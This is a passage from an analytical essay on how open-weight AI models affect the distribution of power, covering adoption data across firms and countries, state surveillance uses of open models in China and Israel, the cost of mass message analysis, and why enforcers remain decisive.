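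Aircraft carriers required both a lot of money and major organizational change. Britain pioneered them, but the United States Navy got the most out of them, and few other countries have operated them well. Suicide bombing costs very little, but only younger groups took it up, while long-established ones such as the Provisional IRA did not. Horowitz expects rich states to keep their lead when an innovation is expensive but easy to absorb, though poorer and more adaptable actors can overtake them if it is cheap and disruptive.

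Publishing a model's weights lowers the financial demand but leaves the organisational demand largely unchanged. The theory therefore gives some support to the view that open weights will upset the existing order, at least for uses that need little compute. Running thousands of agents day and night makes the financial demand high again, and the theory then predicts an advantage for the few who can meet both demands.

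Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, studies whole economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries pull ahead more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, through many industries than by inventing it first. Spreading it takes many engineers of ordinary ability. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemical research, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and became the leading industrial power.

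Ding's argument is encouraging for a country with good technical colleges and no frontier laboratory, since it can download an open model and supply the engineers itself. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this argument among firms in 15 OECD countries, mostly rich ones. Education, computing skills and earlier digitalisation were critical for the use of advanced technologies. Larger firms used them more, and differences in industry did not explain this. But Ding's theory explains the rise of nations better than it explains who gains power within one. A country can have plenty of engineers and still have nearly all of them working for its banks and ministries.

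In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to improve quickly but think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster. The example also points to an inequality missing from Horowitz's and Ding's theories. A government can often change a law that blocks its plans, whereas a charity or small company has to obey it.

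AI may make integration easier. Much of the work is programming, which agents now do well, and an office without engineers could ask an agent to write the software that connects its databases. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. It is easy to check whether a database connection works, so connecting databases should get much cheaper for everyone. Deciding what the office should do differently, and persuading its staff to do it, is open-ended. If agents help least with that work, skilled managers will become scarcer relative to engineers, and weak organisations often lack both.

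### What large companies keep when models are open

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argue that publishing models does little by itself to reduce large technology companies' control over AI. They accept that openness lets outsiders inspect a model, reuse it and build on it. But building or running a large system also requires compute, which most people rent from the same few companies, and good datasets, which are expensive to assemble and need many people to sort and label examples. The most popular frameworks, the software that developers use to build models, came from Meta and Google. Large companies also own the cloud services and office programs through which most customers get their AI.

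On this account, releasing open models can even strengthen a company, because outsiders improve the models for free and the company's methods become the standard. Widder and colleagues call openness necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field. They point out that some of the loudest demands to exempt open models from regulation came from companies that open models would supposedly threaten.

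Two years later, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, checked part of this against download records from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, models from Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads. The share for all companies was about 70 per cent up to 2022 and 37 per cent in 2025, while the share for unaffiliated individuals rose from 17 to 39 per cent.

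Concentration began to rise again in 2025. Among models less than a year old, Chinese models overtook American ones, with 17.1 per cent of downloads against 15.8. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team, together had about 14 per cent. A new kind of intermediary had also appeared, which converts other people's models into formats that run faster or in less memory and so helps people with modest computers. Three such groups accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads.

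Downloads are a poor measure of power, however. Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day, so a hosting company that downloads a model and serves it to a million customers counts as much as a student who tries it once. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with at most 406 million parameters, about a seven-thousandth of K3's size. The mean was 20.8 billion because a minority of users downloaded very large models. Longpre and colleagues infer that model sizes are growing faster than most users can keep up with. Many independent developers use open models, but most of their activity is far from the frontier.

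Prices are better evidence against Widder and colleagues' claim that openness does not lower the cost of deploying large systems at scale. A chip costs the same whatever model it runs, but competition between suppliers limits their markup, as it did with DeepSeek R1. Companies such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, both founded in 2022, have built businesses on running open models that they did not have to train. By Mozilla's figures, the price of the cheapest model about as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, and in August 2026 the best open model cost 30 per cent as much as Claude Fable 5. Better chips and software explain much of the 45-month fall, so openness accounts for only part of it. Prices can also rise, as when DeepSeek more than doubled its charge for output in August 2026.

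In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many suppliers, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. But OpenRouter's customers are not typical, and Longpre and colleagues chose not to use its figures because its range of models and users is limited and favours models that are hard to get elsewhere.

Widder and colleagues were therefore right about the chips, which the new hosting firms mostly buy from Nvidia or rent from other companies that did. They were too pessimistic about competition between models. This competition reduces AI companies' power over their customers, but it does not determine which customers become more powerful relative to the others.

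### Equal access and unequal gains

Researchers have tested what happens when people of different ability get the same AI tool, and the best-known studies disagree. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant to different people at different times. Workers with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly worse work.

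An earlier version of the study estimated that the assistant helped novices and low-skilled workers resolve 34 per cent more problems an hour but had little effect on the best workers. With that gain, a novice who had resolved half as many problems an hour as an expert would resolve about two thirds as many. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the best workers' habits to everyone else.

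The opposite happened in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners for a five-month experiment and gave a random selection of them an AI adviser based on GPT-4. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. It made struggling businesses do nearly 10 per cent worse, while businesses that were already doing well may have gained over 15 per cent. If these estimates are right, a successful owner who had earned twice as much as a struggling one would end up earning about two and a half times as much.

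The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to Otis and colleagues, the difference seems to come from which advice the owners followed. A better model might give bad advice less often, but people would still have to choose the advice that suits their situation, and those who already have good judgment would probably choose better.

The type of work may explain the disagreement. A support worker gets a suggestion for a specific problem and soon finds out whether it helped the customer. A shopkeeper deciding whether to cut prices or advertise has to choose among plausible ideas and wait weeks for the result. Much political work, such as choosing a campaign's message or deciding whether to compromise, is more like the shopkeeper's. If the Kenyan result holds in politics, the same model would help experienced parties and lobbyists more than newcomers. Newcomers should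 catch up on routine work, such as answering letters or filling in forms.

Even the support study is only limited evidence that AI helps the weak, because the tool narrowed a gap between employees of one company, and that company owned the tool. An employer with thousands of staff has records of what its best people do and can pass their methods on to the rest, while one with three employees has little to copy from. The same tool can therefore make workers within a firm more equal and widen the gap between that firm and its smaller competitors.

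### Which firms use AI, and how much

Studies usually find that large firms use AI more than small ones. According to the OECD (2026), 20.2 per cent of firms in its member countries with data used AI in 2025, up from 8.7 per cent two years earlier. *SME AI adoption gap widens*, from ICSB, an international association for small business, compares the OECD's figures by firm size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated the American averages below from the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey. They are based on a different question and on even smaller firms, so the last row is not a continuation of the first two.

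| Share of firms using AI | Small | Large | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD countries, 2023 | 7.0% | 30.4% | 4.3 | 23 points |
| OECD countries, 2025 | 17.5% | 52.1% | 3.0 | 35 points |
| United States, October 2026 (5–9 staff and 250 or more) | 21.1% | 40.7% | 1.9 | 20 points |

In OECD countries, the ratio between large and small firms' AI adoption rates has fallen while the difference has grown, so optimists and pessimists can both cite the same data. The ratio has fallen partly because large firms' adoption cannot exceed 100 per cent. Small firms are therefore bound to catch up eventually on this measure, whether or not they benefit as much from the technology.

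Estimates also depend heavily on whom the survey asks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three American surveys from late 2025. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78 per cent of workers worked for firms that used AI. All three can be true because most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. Allen finds it hard to tell from adoption rates alone whether AI favours the largest firms or helps small ones compete. A large firm is more likely to have somebody who uses AI, and can truthfully report using it even if AI makes little difference to the business.

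Figures on how deeply firms use AI are more informative, and they are low nearly everywhere. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 117,000 responses to the Census survey, which had a response rate of roughly one in ten. It found that 57 per cent of firms using AI did so in three or fewer functions, such as marketing or IT. In the euro area, only 7 per cent of firms described their use as significant, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Inc. Arabia's *OECD Report* describes a survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized businesses, which were reached online and so were more digital than most. Of these, 61 per cent used AI, but three quarters of the users were "novices" with basic tools for isolated jobs.

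*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms did better commercially the more functions and tasks they used AI for and the more they invested in changing their operations. We would expect this if the ability to integrate AI decides who benefits, but it could also mean that successful firms have money to spare for AI.

So far the gains are small. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Judging by these figures, AI had hardly widened or narrowed the gap between most firms by early 2026. Large firms are better placed for the changes to come because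 they have more records, specialists and cash, but no one has yet measured how much of an advantage these give when firms use identical models.

### Differences between countries

Countries with the same access to open weights use AI at very different rates. In 2025, 42 per cent of businesses in Denmark used AI, compared with 5.2 per cent in Romania, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Both countries are in the European Union, with the same market and much the same law, and people in both can download the same models.

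Chips also do not explain who uses AI most. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) ranks the United States 21st, with 31.3 per cent of working-age people using generative AI in early 2026, even though the country has most of the world's AI compute. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 per cent. Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it is useful here, although these figures count anyone who uses a chatbot, whereas Ding is concerned with engineers who rebuild industries around a technology.

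The gap in AI use between rich and poor regions is growing. Campus Technology's *Global AI Use Rises as Adoption Gap Continues to Widen* (2026) cites Microsoft figures that put use at 27.5 per cent in the Global North and 15.4 per cent in the Global South. Open models were free to download throughout this time. The gap might have grown faster without them, but they have not been enough to close it.

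### Slow bureaucracies and quick beginners

National governments are not the most advanced users of AI, despite their size. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37 per cent had put AI to use, typically for one or two purposes. Seventy per cent said a lack of skills was a barrier. In 2025 a parliamentary committee reported that about 28 per cent of central government's computer systems were out of date, and that poor data was holding AI back.

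Governments have adopted AI faster since that survey. The US Government Accountability Office counted 571 uses of AI at eleven federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, and uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. But these counts don't measure results. A British trial gave 20,000 officials Microsoft's AI assistant, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that the time saved made the department more productive.

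Governments are slow partly because they have to follow procurement rules, keep records for auditors and explain their decisions to courts, all of which protect the public. An authoritarian government can skip some of these steps, so delay is a weaker safeguard for its citizens, who need it most. Such a government may still be slowed by muddled files and by officials who are afraid to report that a project has failed.

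Small organisations have fewer people to persuade. In the American data for October 2026, 23.3 per cent of firms with one to four employees used AI, slightly more than the 21.1 per cent of firms with five to nine. Age also seems to matter. Yotzov and colleagues found more use at younger firms, and in the euro area the leaders included firms founded around or after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A firm that starts with the technology has no old procedures to replace, which is the advantage young organisations have in Horowitz's theory. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar point about nimble users of new tools.

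This kind of speed also does not require formal adoption. Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not adopted it. Officials can do the same, but only for tasks that one person can do alone. For example, an official can use a chatbot to draft letters, but usually has no right to connect it to the ministry's records.

How long a head start lasts depends on what the slower side is building. A campaign group of six people can try a new open model the day it comes out, and may have the better tool for a year or two while a ministry writes its tender. But the group can still read only as much as six people and a model can manage. Once the ministry has connected a model to its files, it can apply it to every case in the country, and each later improvement in the weights applies to all of those cases at once.

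## Surveillance data joined to a public model

The files that a ministry connects to a model can matter more than the model. Anyone can download K3, but its weights contain no record of who a particular schoolteacher called last night. The phone company has that record, and so does any agency that can order the company to hand it over.

### What private records add

Most organisations can connect records to a model without changing its weights. Their software turns the records into text, for instance by transcribing calls, and indexes them so that a search can find passages by meaning as well as by exact wording. When an official asks a question, the software adds the relevant passages to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. This method, called retrieval, makes it much easier to connect scattered facts. A model may link a nickname in a text message, a number plate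 and a hotel booking to the same person, and can then summarise years of that person's life on one page.

An organisation can also fine-tune a model on its records. Fine-tuning works well for teaching it a dialect, a profession's jargon or the kinds of message an agency wants to see. But it is a poor way to store facts about individuals, because the model may mix them up or invent details, and engineers would have to retrain it whenever a record changed.

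Data that makes a model more capable is different from data about the people an agency targets. A representative of iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, called police reports a particularly valuable input because there are so many of them, according to The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream*. The company says its speech model recognises 202 Chinese dialects. If iFlytek published the weights, anyone who downloaded them would get that ability.

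Downloading a model does not give the user data about the people they want to target. In 2025, people apparently linked to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT, a closed model, who funded an X account that criticised the government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) reports that the model found only public information, which answered neither question. An agency with the right bank and phone records might have answered both.

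### The cost of reading everyone's messages

Until recently, a state that intercepted everybody's messages could not read most of them. Chinese police long had far more data than they could process, according to netaskari, in *Smart policing with Chinese characters*. Cheap language models largely remove that limit. Suppose that 10 million people each send 40 messages a day, and that a message has 30 tokens:

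10,000,000 × 40 × 30 = 12 billion tokens a day

At $0.10 per million tokens, a model can read all of them for $1,200 a day, or about 4 cents per person per year. This is a cautious price for a small open model, since even the enormous K3 cost as little as 8 cents per million tokens in SemiAnalysis's tests. The real bill would be higher, because the model's instructions and output also use tokens. But even ten times the bill would be less than 50 cents per person per year.

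Human reviewers would cost far more than the model. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that Chinese companies most often offer online content reviewers $420 to $840 a month. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each message gets through 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so 400 million messages a day would take about 69,000 reviewers. At $420 a month each, they would cost nearly $1 million a day, about 800 times as much as the model.

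When reading messages costs so little, the main constraint is getting access to them. An opposition party could also raise $1,200 a day, but no phone company would give it the nation's text messages. Even a state cannot get everything, because services with end-to-end encryption, such as Signal and WhatsApp, cannot read what their users write. To get those messages, an agency has to break into a phone or persuade someone in the conversation to share them. But in most countries only the state and a few large companies could collect private messages on this scale, and everyone else, even with the same model and budget, can read only what people post in public.

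### Israel's model of spoken Arabic

Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was building a language model from intercepted Palestinian conversations, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a 2025 investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. One source said the unit had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Existing models could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers but not spoken dialects, and the internet has few transcripts of ordinary conversation. A security source explained that a call in which somebody says they are waiting outside the school is useless to an intelligence officer but "gold" for training.

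The calls also record what particular people said. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as army reservists, said that an officer could use such a tool to find out whether two people had ever met. Unit 8200 already used smaller models to transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and pick out people who expressed anger at the occupation. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that these models, together with mass surveillance, had led to many more arrests.

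The investigation did not establish whether the army had used the large model, or whether its engineers had started from open weights. They had first asked OpenAI to let them run its closed model on an isolated network, and OpenAI refused. An agency in that position today could download K3 without asking anyone. It would still need the recordings, which Israel has because it controls the Palestinian telephone network.

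### Chinese police and censors

OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to correct the code of a tool for monitoring social media. The model most often specified in the code for the analysis was Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta that is small enough to run on a home computer. According to sales pitches, the tool searched for calls to protest about human rights in China, and its results went to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had deployed the tool. One operator also referred to DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, though not clearly in connection with it.

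OpenAI banned the accounts, but neither OpenAI nor Meta could switch off a downloaded copy of Llama. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a later case in which users who seemed to work for Chinese public security asked ChatGPT to design a system for watching "key persons" online. ChatGPT gave them general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. Such limits on closed models protect people less when a capable open model is available.

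Many Chinese police forces now use DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight (see Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*). In February 2025, Hangzhou added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city. Ryan and colleagues report that a county police bureau in Gansu uses DeepSeek with video feeds and sensors to analyse suspects' movements, and that Fujian's prison administration uses it to build profiles from prisoners' communications, family background and risk assessments. The police and prisons could get the model for free, but they had spent years gathering the records they use with it.

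Official announcements probably make these systems sound more advanced than they are. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that most police applications were still pilots, and that officers mainly used DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. Local authorities are also adding language models to millions of old surveillance cameras, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. The article summarises a Financial Times investigation and does not say whether the models are open-weight.

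A public model also has gaps that only somebody with the right data can fill. DeepSeek and most commercial Chinese models are weak in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because these languages have too few speakers in China to be profitable. The state therefore pays for its own models, which a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing develops to monitor public opinion in these languages. The laboratory also shares language data with six regional universities. It is unclear from ASPI's study whether the laboratory publishes its models' weights or built on another developer's.

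Online censorship relies mainly on systems that large companies built themselves. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell theirs to smaller firms, which the law requires to censor their users. The study does not identify the underlying models as open-weight. Baidu's platform sorts posts by risk and leaves satire, coded language and other difficult cases to human reviewers. Job advertisements from 2025 still listed "political acumen" as a requirement for reviewers, whose duties included reporting the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it. These corrections build up a record of what the censors want, and companies without such reviewers do not have that record.

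### Democracies and data brokers

Democratic governments are building similar tools. According to +972 Magazine, the CIA has a tool like ChatGPT for analysing publicly available information, and British intelligence agencies are developing their own language models. The magazine does not say whether any of these are open-weight. In November 2024, Meta allowed American national security agencies to use its open-weight Llama models. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas. Axios did not identify the model.

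Democratic governments can also buy data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. Data brokers collect personal information from phone apps, shops and public registers and sell it to advertisers, insurers and government agencies. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the US director of national intelligence warned that agencies could now buy the kind of information about nearly everyone that they could once get only by targeting a particular person, if at all. Brokers and their customers seldom disclose which models they run on this data, so it is hard to tell how much open-weight models contribute.

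Data brokers sometimes sell private investigators and newspapers the same phone location data they sell the police. But location data for a whole country costs far more than running a small model on it, and the police can combine what they buy with tax, border and criminal records that no broker sells.

### "AI-tocracy": evidence from facial recognition

Some of the best evidence that AI and surveillance data together strengthen a government comes from facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database of worldwide news reports. They compared these with nearly 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition companies. In one of these contracts, a police department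 in Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Some other change in a prefecture might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues used weather to help isolate the effect of unrest. Thunder and rain affect whether people gather, but give the police no other obvious reason to buy software. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of local weather and unrest elsewhere in China that best predicted local unrest. When they used only this predicted unrest, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

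It was harder to find out whether the software worked, because police buy most of it where unrest is already likely, so a simple comparison could make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues tested whether weather that usually brings unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. An increase of one standard deviation in AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, while cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. The earlier formula, R = L + A·C, likewise implies that data adds little power without a model to process it.

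AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no such effect, which counts against the explanation that these prefectures were simply better run. But nobody assigned the software at random. The estimate for AI without cameras is also rather uncertain. It was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level in the basic test, but reached the usual 5 per cent level once the researchers adjusted for population. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

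The companies also benefited. Within two years of its first police contract after a period of unrest, a firm produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts generally raised output more than contracts from other agencies in places with similar levels of unrest.

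Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) attributes the strength of Chinese facial-recognition companies to the surveillance data they receive from the state. Their state contracts also brought money and connections, so data probably does not explain all of that strength. The software was specialised and did not come from open-weight language models. If a firm published weights trained on police data, a foreign government could download them and gain the firm's ability to recognise faces, but it would need its own cameras and file of names and photographs.

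### When people hide what they think

When a government punishes dissent, people conceal it, which makes the data the government collects unreliable. In *Foreign Affairs*, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace criticised the idea that AI would give dictatorships a decisive advantage. Farrell's 2023 Crooked Timber post, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, restates the argument. Officials adjust the figures their careers depend on, and machine learning cannot produce good results from bad figures.

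In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang describes a related difficulty among citizens, called the authoritarian data problem: people who live under repression choose their words strategically, so their writing is less useful for training AI. Yang tested this with data on censorship in China. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI became less accurate at censoring as earlier censorship and repression increased. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people say what they really think.

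According to Yang's *Authoritarianism could poison AI*, changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data are not enough to solve the problem. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, by Yang and Roberts, points out that data from freer countries does help, because people there write openly about things that censors want to recognise. Open weights may be one way for censors to benefit from such data, since developers train these models on text from around the world. This is an inference from Yang's result, and the experiment did not test it. If it is right, publishing weights helps repressive states with a weakness they cannot easily fix by themselves.

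The problem also affects some records more than others. People are careful about what they post, but their phone locations and train tickets do not depend on what they are willing to say. In 2025, OpenAI banned a user who had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Such a tool could work even if every traveller publicly praised the government. OpenAI could not find out which model the tool was meant to use or whether anyone had built it.

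### False alarms

Few people are active dissidents, so even an accurate model built to find them will mostly flag other people. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, consider a system that is 99 per cent accurate in a country where one person in 10,000 is a real threat to the regime. Among the 10 million people in the earlier example, it would flag 990 of the 1,000 real opponents and about 100,000 other people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be a real opponent.

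Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that, however much processing power a government has, it must either flag fewer people and miss more opponents or flag more and anger the innocent. That is right for a single test of fixed accuracy, but an agency can test again. If a second check were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would leave about 980 opponents and 1,000 innocent people flagged. Running the same model over the same messages would not do this, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes. Comparing the messages with payment or travel records might, so an agency with many kinds of records can correct errors that an agency with a single source cannot, whatever its computing power.

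Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at identifying a known person than at predicting who will cause trouble. In late 2022 China's surveillance did not prevent nationwide protests against covid restrictions, but Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities later traced and visited even protesters who had covered their faces. Errors also matter less to an agency that does not have to convince a court. Israeli intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that a vague suspicion is often enough to detain a Palestinian in the West Bank without charge.

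### Data that citizens have about the state

Researchers and reporters can also use data to watch governments. Leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources revealed that Unit 8200 was storing a huge archive of Palestinian calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*. Researchers use satellite images to document human-rights abuses, and both ASPI's study and *AI-tocracy* drew on contracts that the Chinese government itself had made available. In 2024, reporters from the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk got 3.6 billion phone locations as a free sample from a data broker, and could use them to follow people who worked at intelligence agencies and military sites.

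A newspaper could also use a model to read ten million leaked pages of 500 tokens each for about $500, at $0.10 per million tokens. But it has to wait for a leak, and a government can stop publishing its contracts, while an agency that taps a phone network gets new messages every day.

### Whether the law limits collection

Nobody can withdraw model weights once they are published, so legal limits on this kind of surveillance have to apply to the data or to its use. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified after he demonstrated alone in 2019. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. Russia had already stopped recognising the court's authority, so the precedent matters mostly in countries that were less likely to reject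 it.

European Union law restricts how companies and police use personal data, and the AI Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places. Both sets of rules allow exceptions, and neither covers national security agencies, which are the most likely to have a whole population's messages. China's data-protection law applies to state bodies but lets them process data for their official duties. The Communist Party also controls the police, prosecutors and courts, so citizens have no independent body to enforce the law against the state.

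American law makes it harder for the government to demand location data than to buy it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it did not think this ruling applied to location data it bought from a broker. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to stop such purchases without a court order, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. Late that year, the Federal Trade Commission moved to restrict one large broker's sales of sensitive location data, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

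Suppliers sometimes set limits where the law does not. In September 2025 Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to some of its technology because the unit had broken the company's terms of service by storing intercepted calls on Azure (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, 2025). An army that stores its recordings and runs an open-weight model on its own servers has no cloud supplier that could cut off its access.

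## Police, soldiers and officials: the force that weights do not supply

An agency that has found its critics in a mass of phone records still needs people to visit their homes, cancel their licences or stop their salaries. Downloading a model does not provide these enforcers, a term that also covers soldiers and any machines that can make others comply.

### From an answer to compliance

Suppose a ministry and an opposition newspaper run the same model. The ministry uses it to check the newspaper's tax returns and learns that the paper wrongly deducted some expenses. The newspaper uses it to check the ministry's published contracts and learns that a minister's brother-in-law charged twice for the same road.

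The ministry decides on an audit and orders the tax office to carry it out. Two inspectors arrive, and the newspaper pays the fine because the tax office could otherwise take the money from its bank account. The newspaper can also decide what to do, but it has no officials to carry out its decisions. It can print the story and ask a prosecutor to investigate, but if the prosecutor answers to the government, nothing more may happen. To achieve more, citizens have to rely on officials they don't command, for instance by winning a judgment that a bailiff will carry out, or persuade many people to act together.

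The same advice is worth more to the ministry because its decisions are more likely to be carried out. Suppose the model raises the share of good decisions from 60 to 90 per cent on both sides. If officials carry out 95 per cent of the ministry's orders and people comply with 90 per cent of those, the ministry gets the result it wants in 77 per cent of cases, up from 51. If only 5 per cent of the newspaper's requests lead anyone to act, its success rate rises from 3 to 4.5 per cent. The ratio of their success rates stays at about 17 to 1, but the ministry gains 26 percentage points and the newspaper 1.5.

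A case from Venezuela shows what officials can do with public information. In 2004 the government of Hugo Chávez identified several million voters who had petitioned to remove him from office, and distributed the list to its officials through a simple computer program called Maisanta. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, cites research that found that the earnings of those listed as opponents fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. A pro-Chávez legislator had put names of petitioners online, where anyone could read them, but the opposition had no public jobs or contracts to withhold from Chávez's supporters.

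### Why rulers need many people to obey

Enforcers are also a ruler's weakness, because they can refuse orders. The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, who far outnumber their governors. He added that a Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards by their opinions. President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines lost power in 1986 after his defence minister and a senior general turned against him and troops refused to fire on the crowds blocking their way.

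The best-known statistics on such refusals come from a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. It covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which sought to change a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Where the regime responded with violence, defections by its security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. The article counts only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders as defections, not ordinary desertion by individuals.

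Such defections occurred in 52 per cent of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of the successful violent ones, so many campaigns won without them. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in many of the European revolutions of 1989, civilians and bureaucrats withdrew their support even though the security forces did not. A ruler depends on clerks, managers and engineers as well as soldiers.

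The figures don't prove that defections bring rulers down, since soldiers are also more likely to abandon a ruler who is already losing. Stephan and Chenoweth also found no statistically significant effect of nonviolence on defections, although they had expected one. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025) still call the evidence for this effect limited and mixed, which they attribute to measures that lump different kinds of disloyalty together.

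Chenoweth and Stephan later expanded the article into a book of the same name (2011), whose numbers are now disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) concluded in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured nonviolence. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026, and in August they released a working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about whether peaceful movements do better than violent ones. The argument about obedience depends only on the weaker claim that a ruler whose forces stop carrying out orders is in serious trouble.

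According to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, governments have defeated about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010. That period began more than a decade before any government had a capable language model, so AI cannot be the main cause, but it may make these defeats even more common.

### Stopping opposition before it forms

A ruler who prevents a crowd from gathering never has to find out whether soldiers would shoot at it. The political scientist Minxin Pei calls this preventive repression, and in an interview with Cheung (2024) he says it is much cheaper than cracking down after a protest has begun, as China did at Tiananmen in 1989.

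Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, built a mathematical model of what happens to prevention when technology helps both sides. A government chooses how much effort r to put into prevention, which stops an opposition group from organising with probability S(r). The group chooses how much effort p to put into mobilising people. If the government has not stopped it, the group brings the government down with probability G(p). The government therefore falls with probability

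(1 − S(r)) × G(p)

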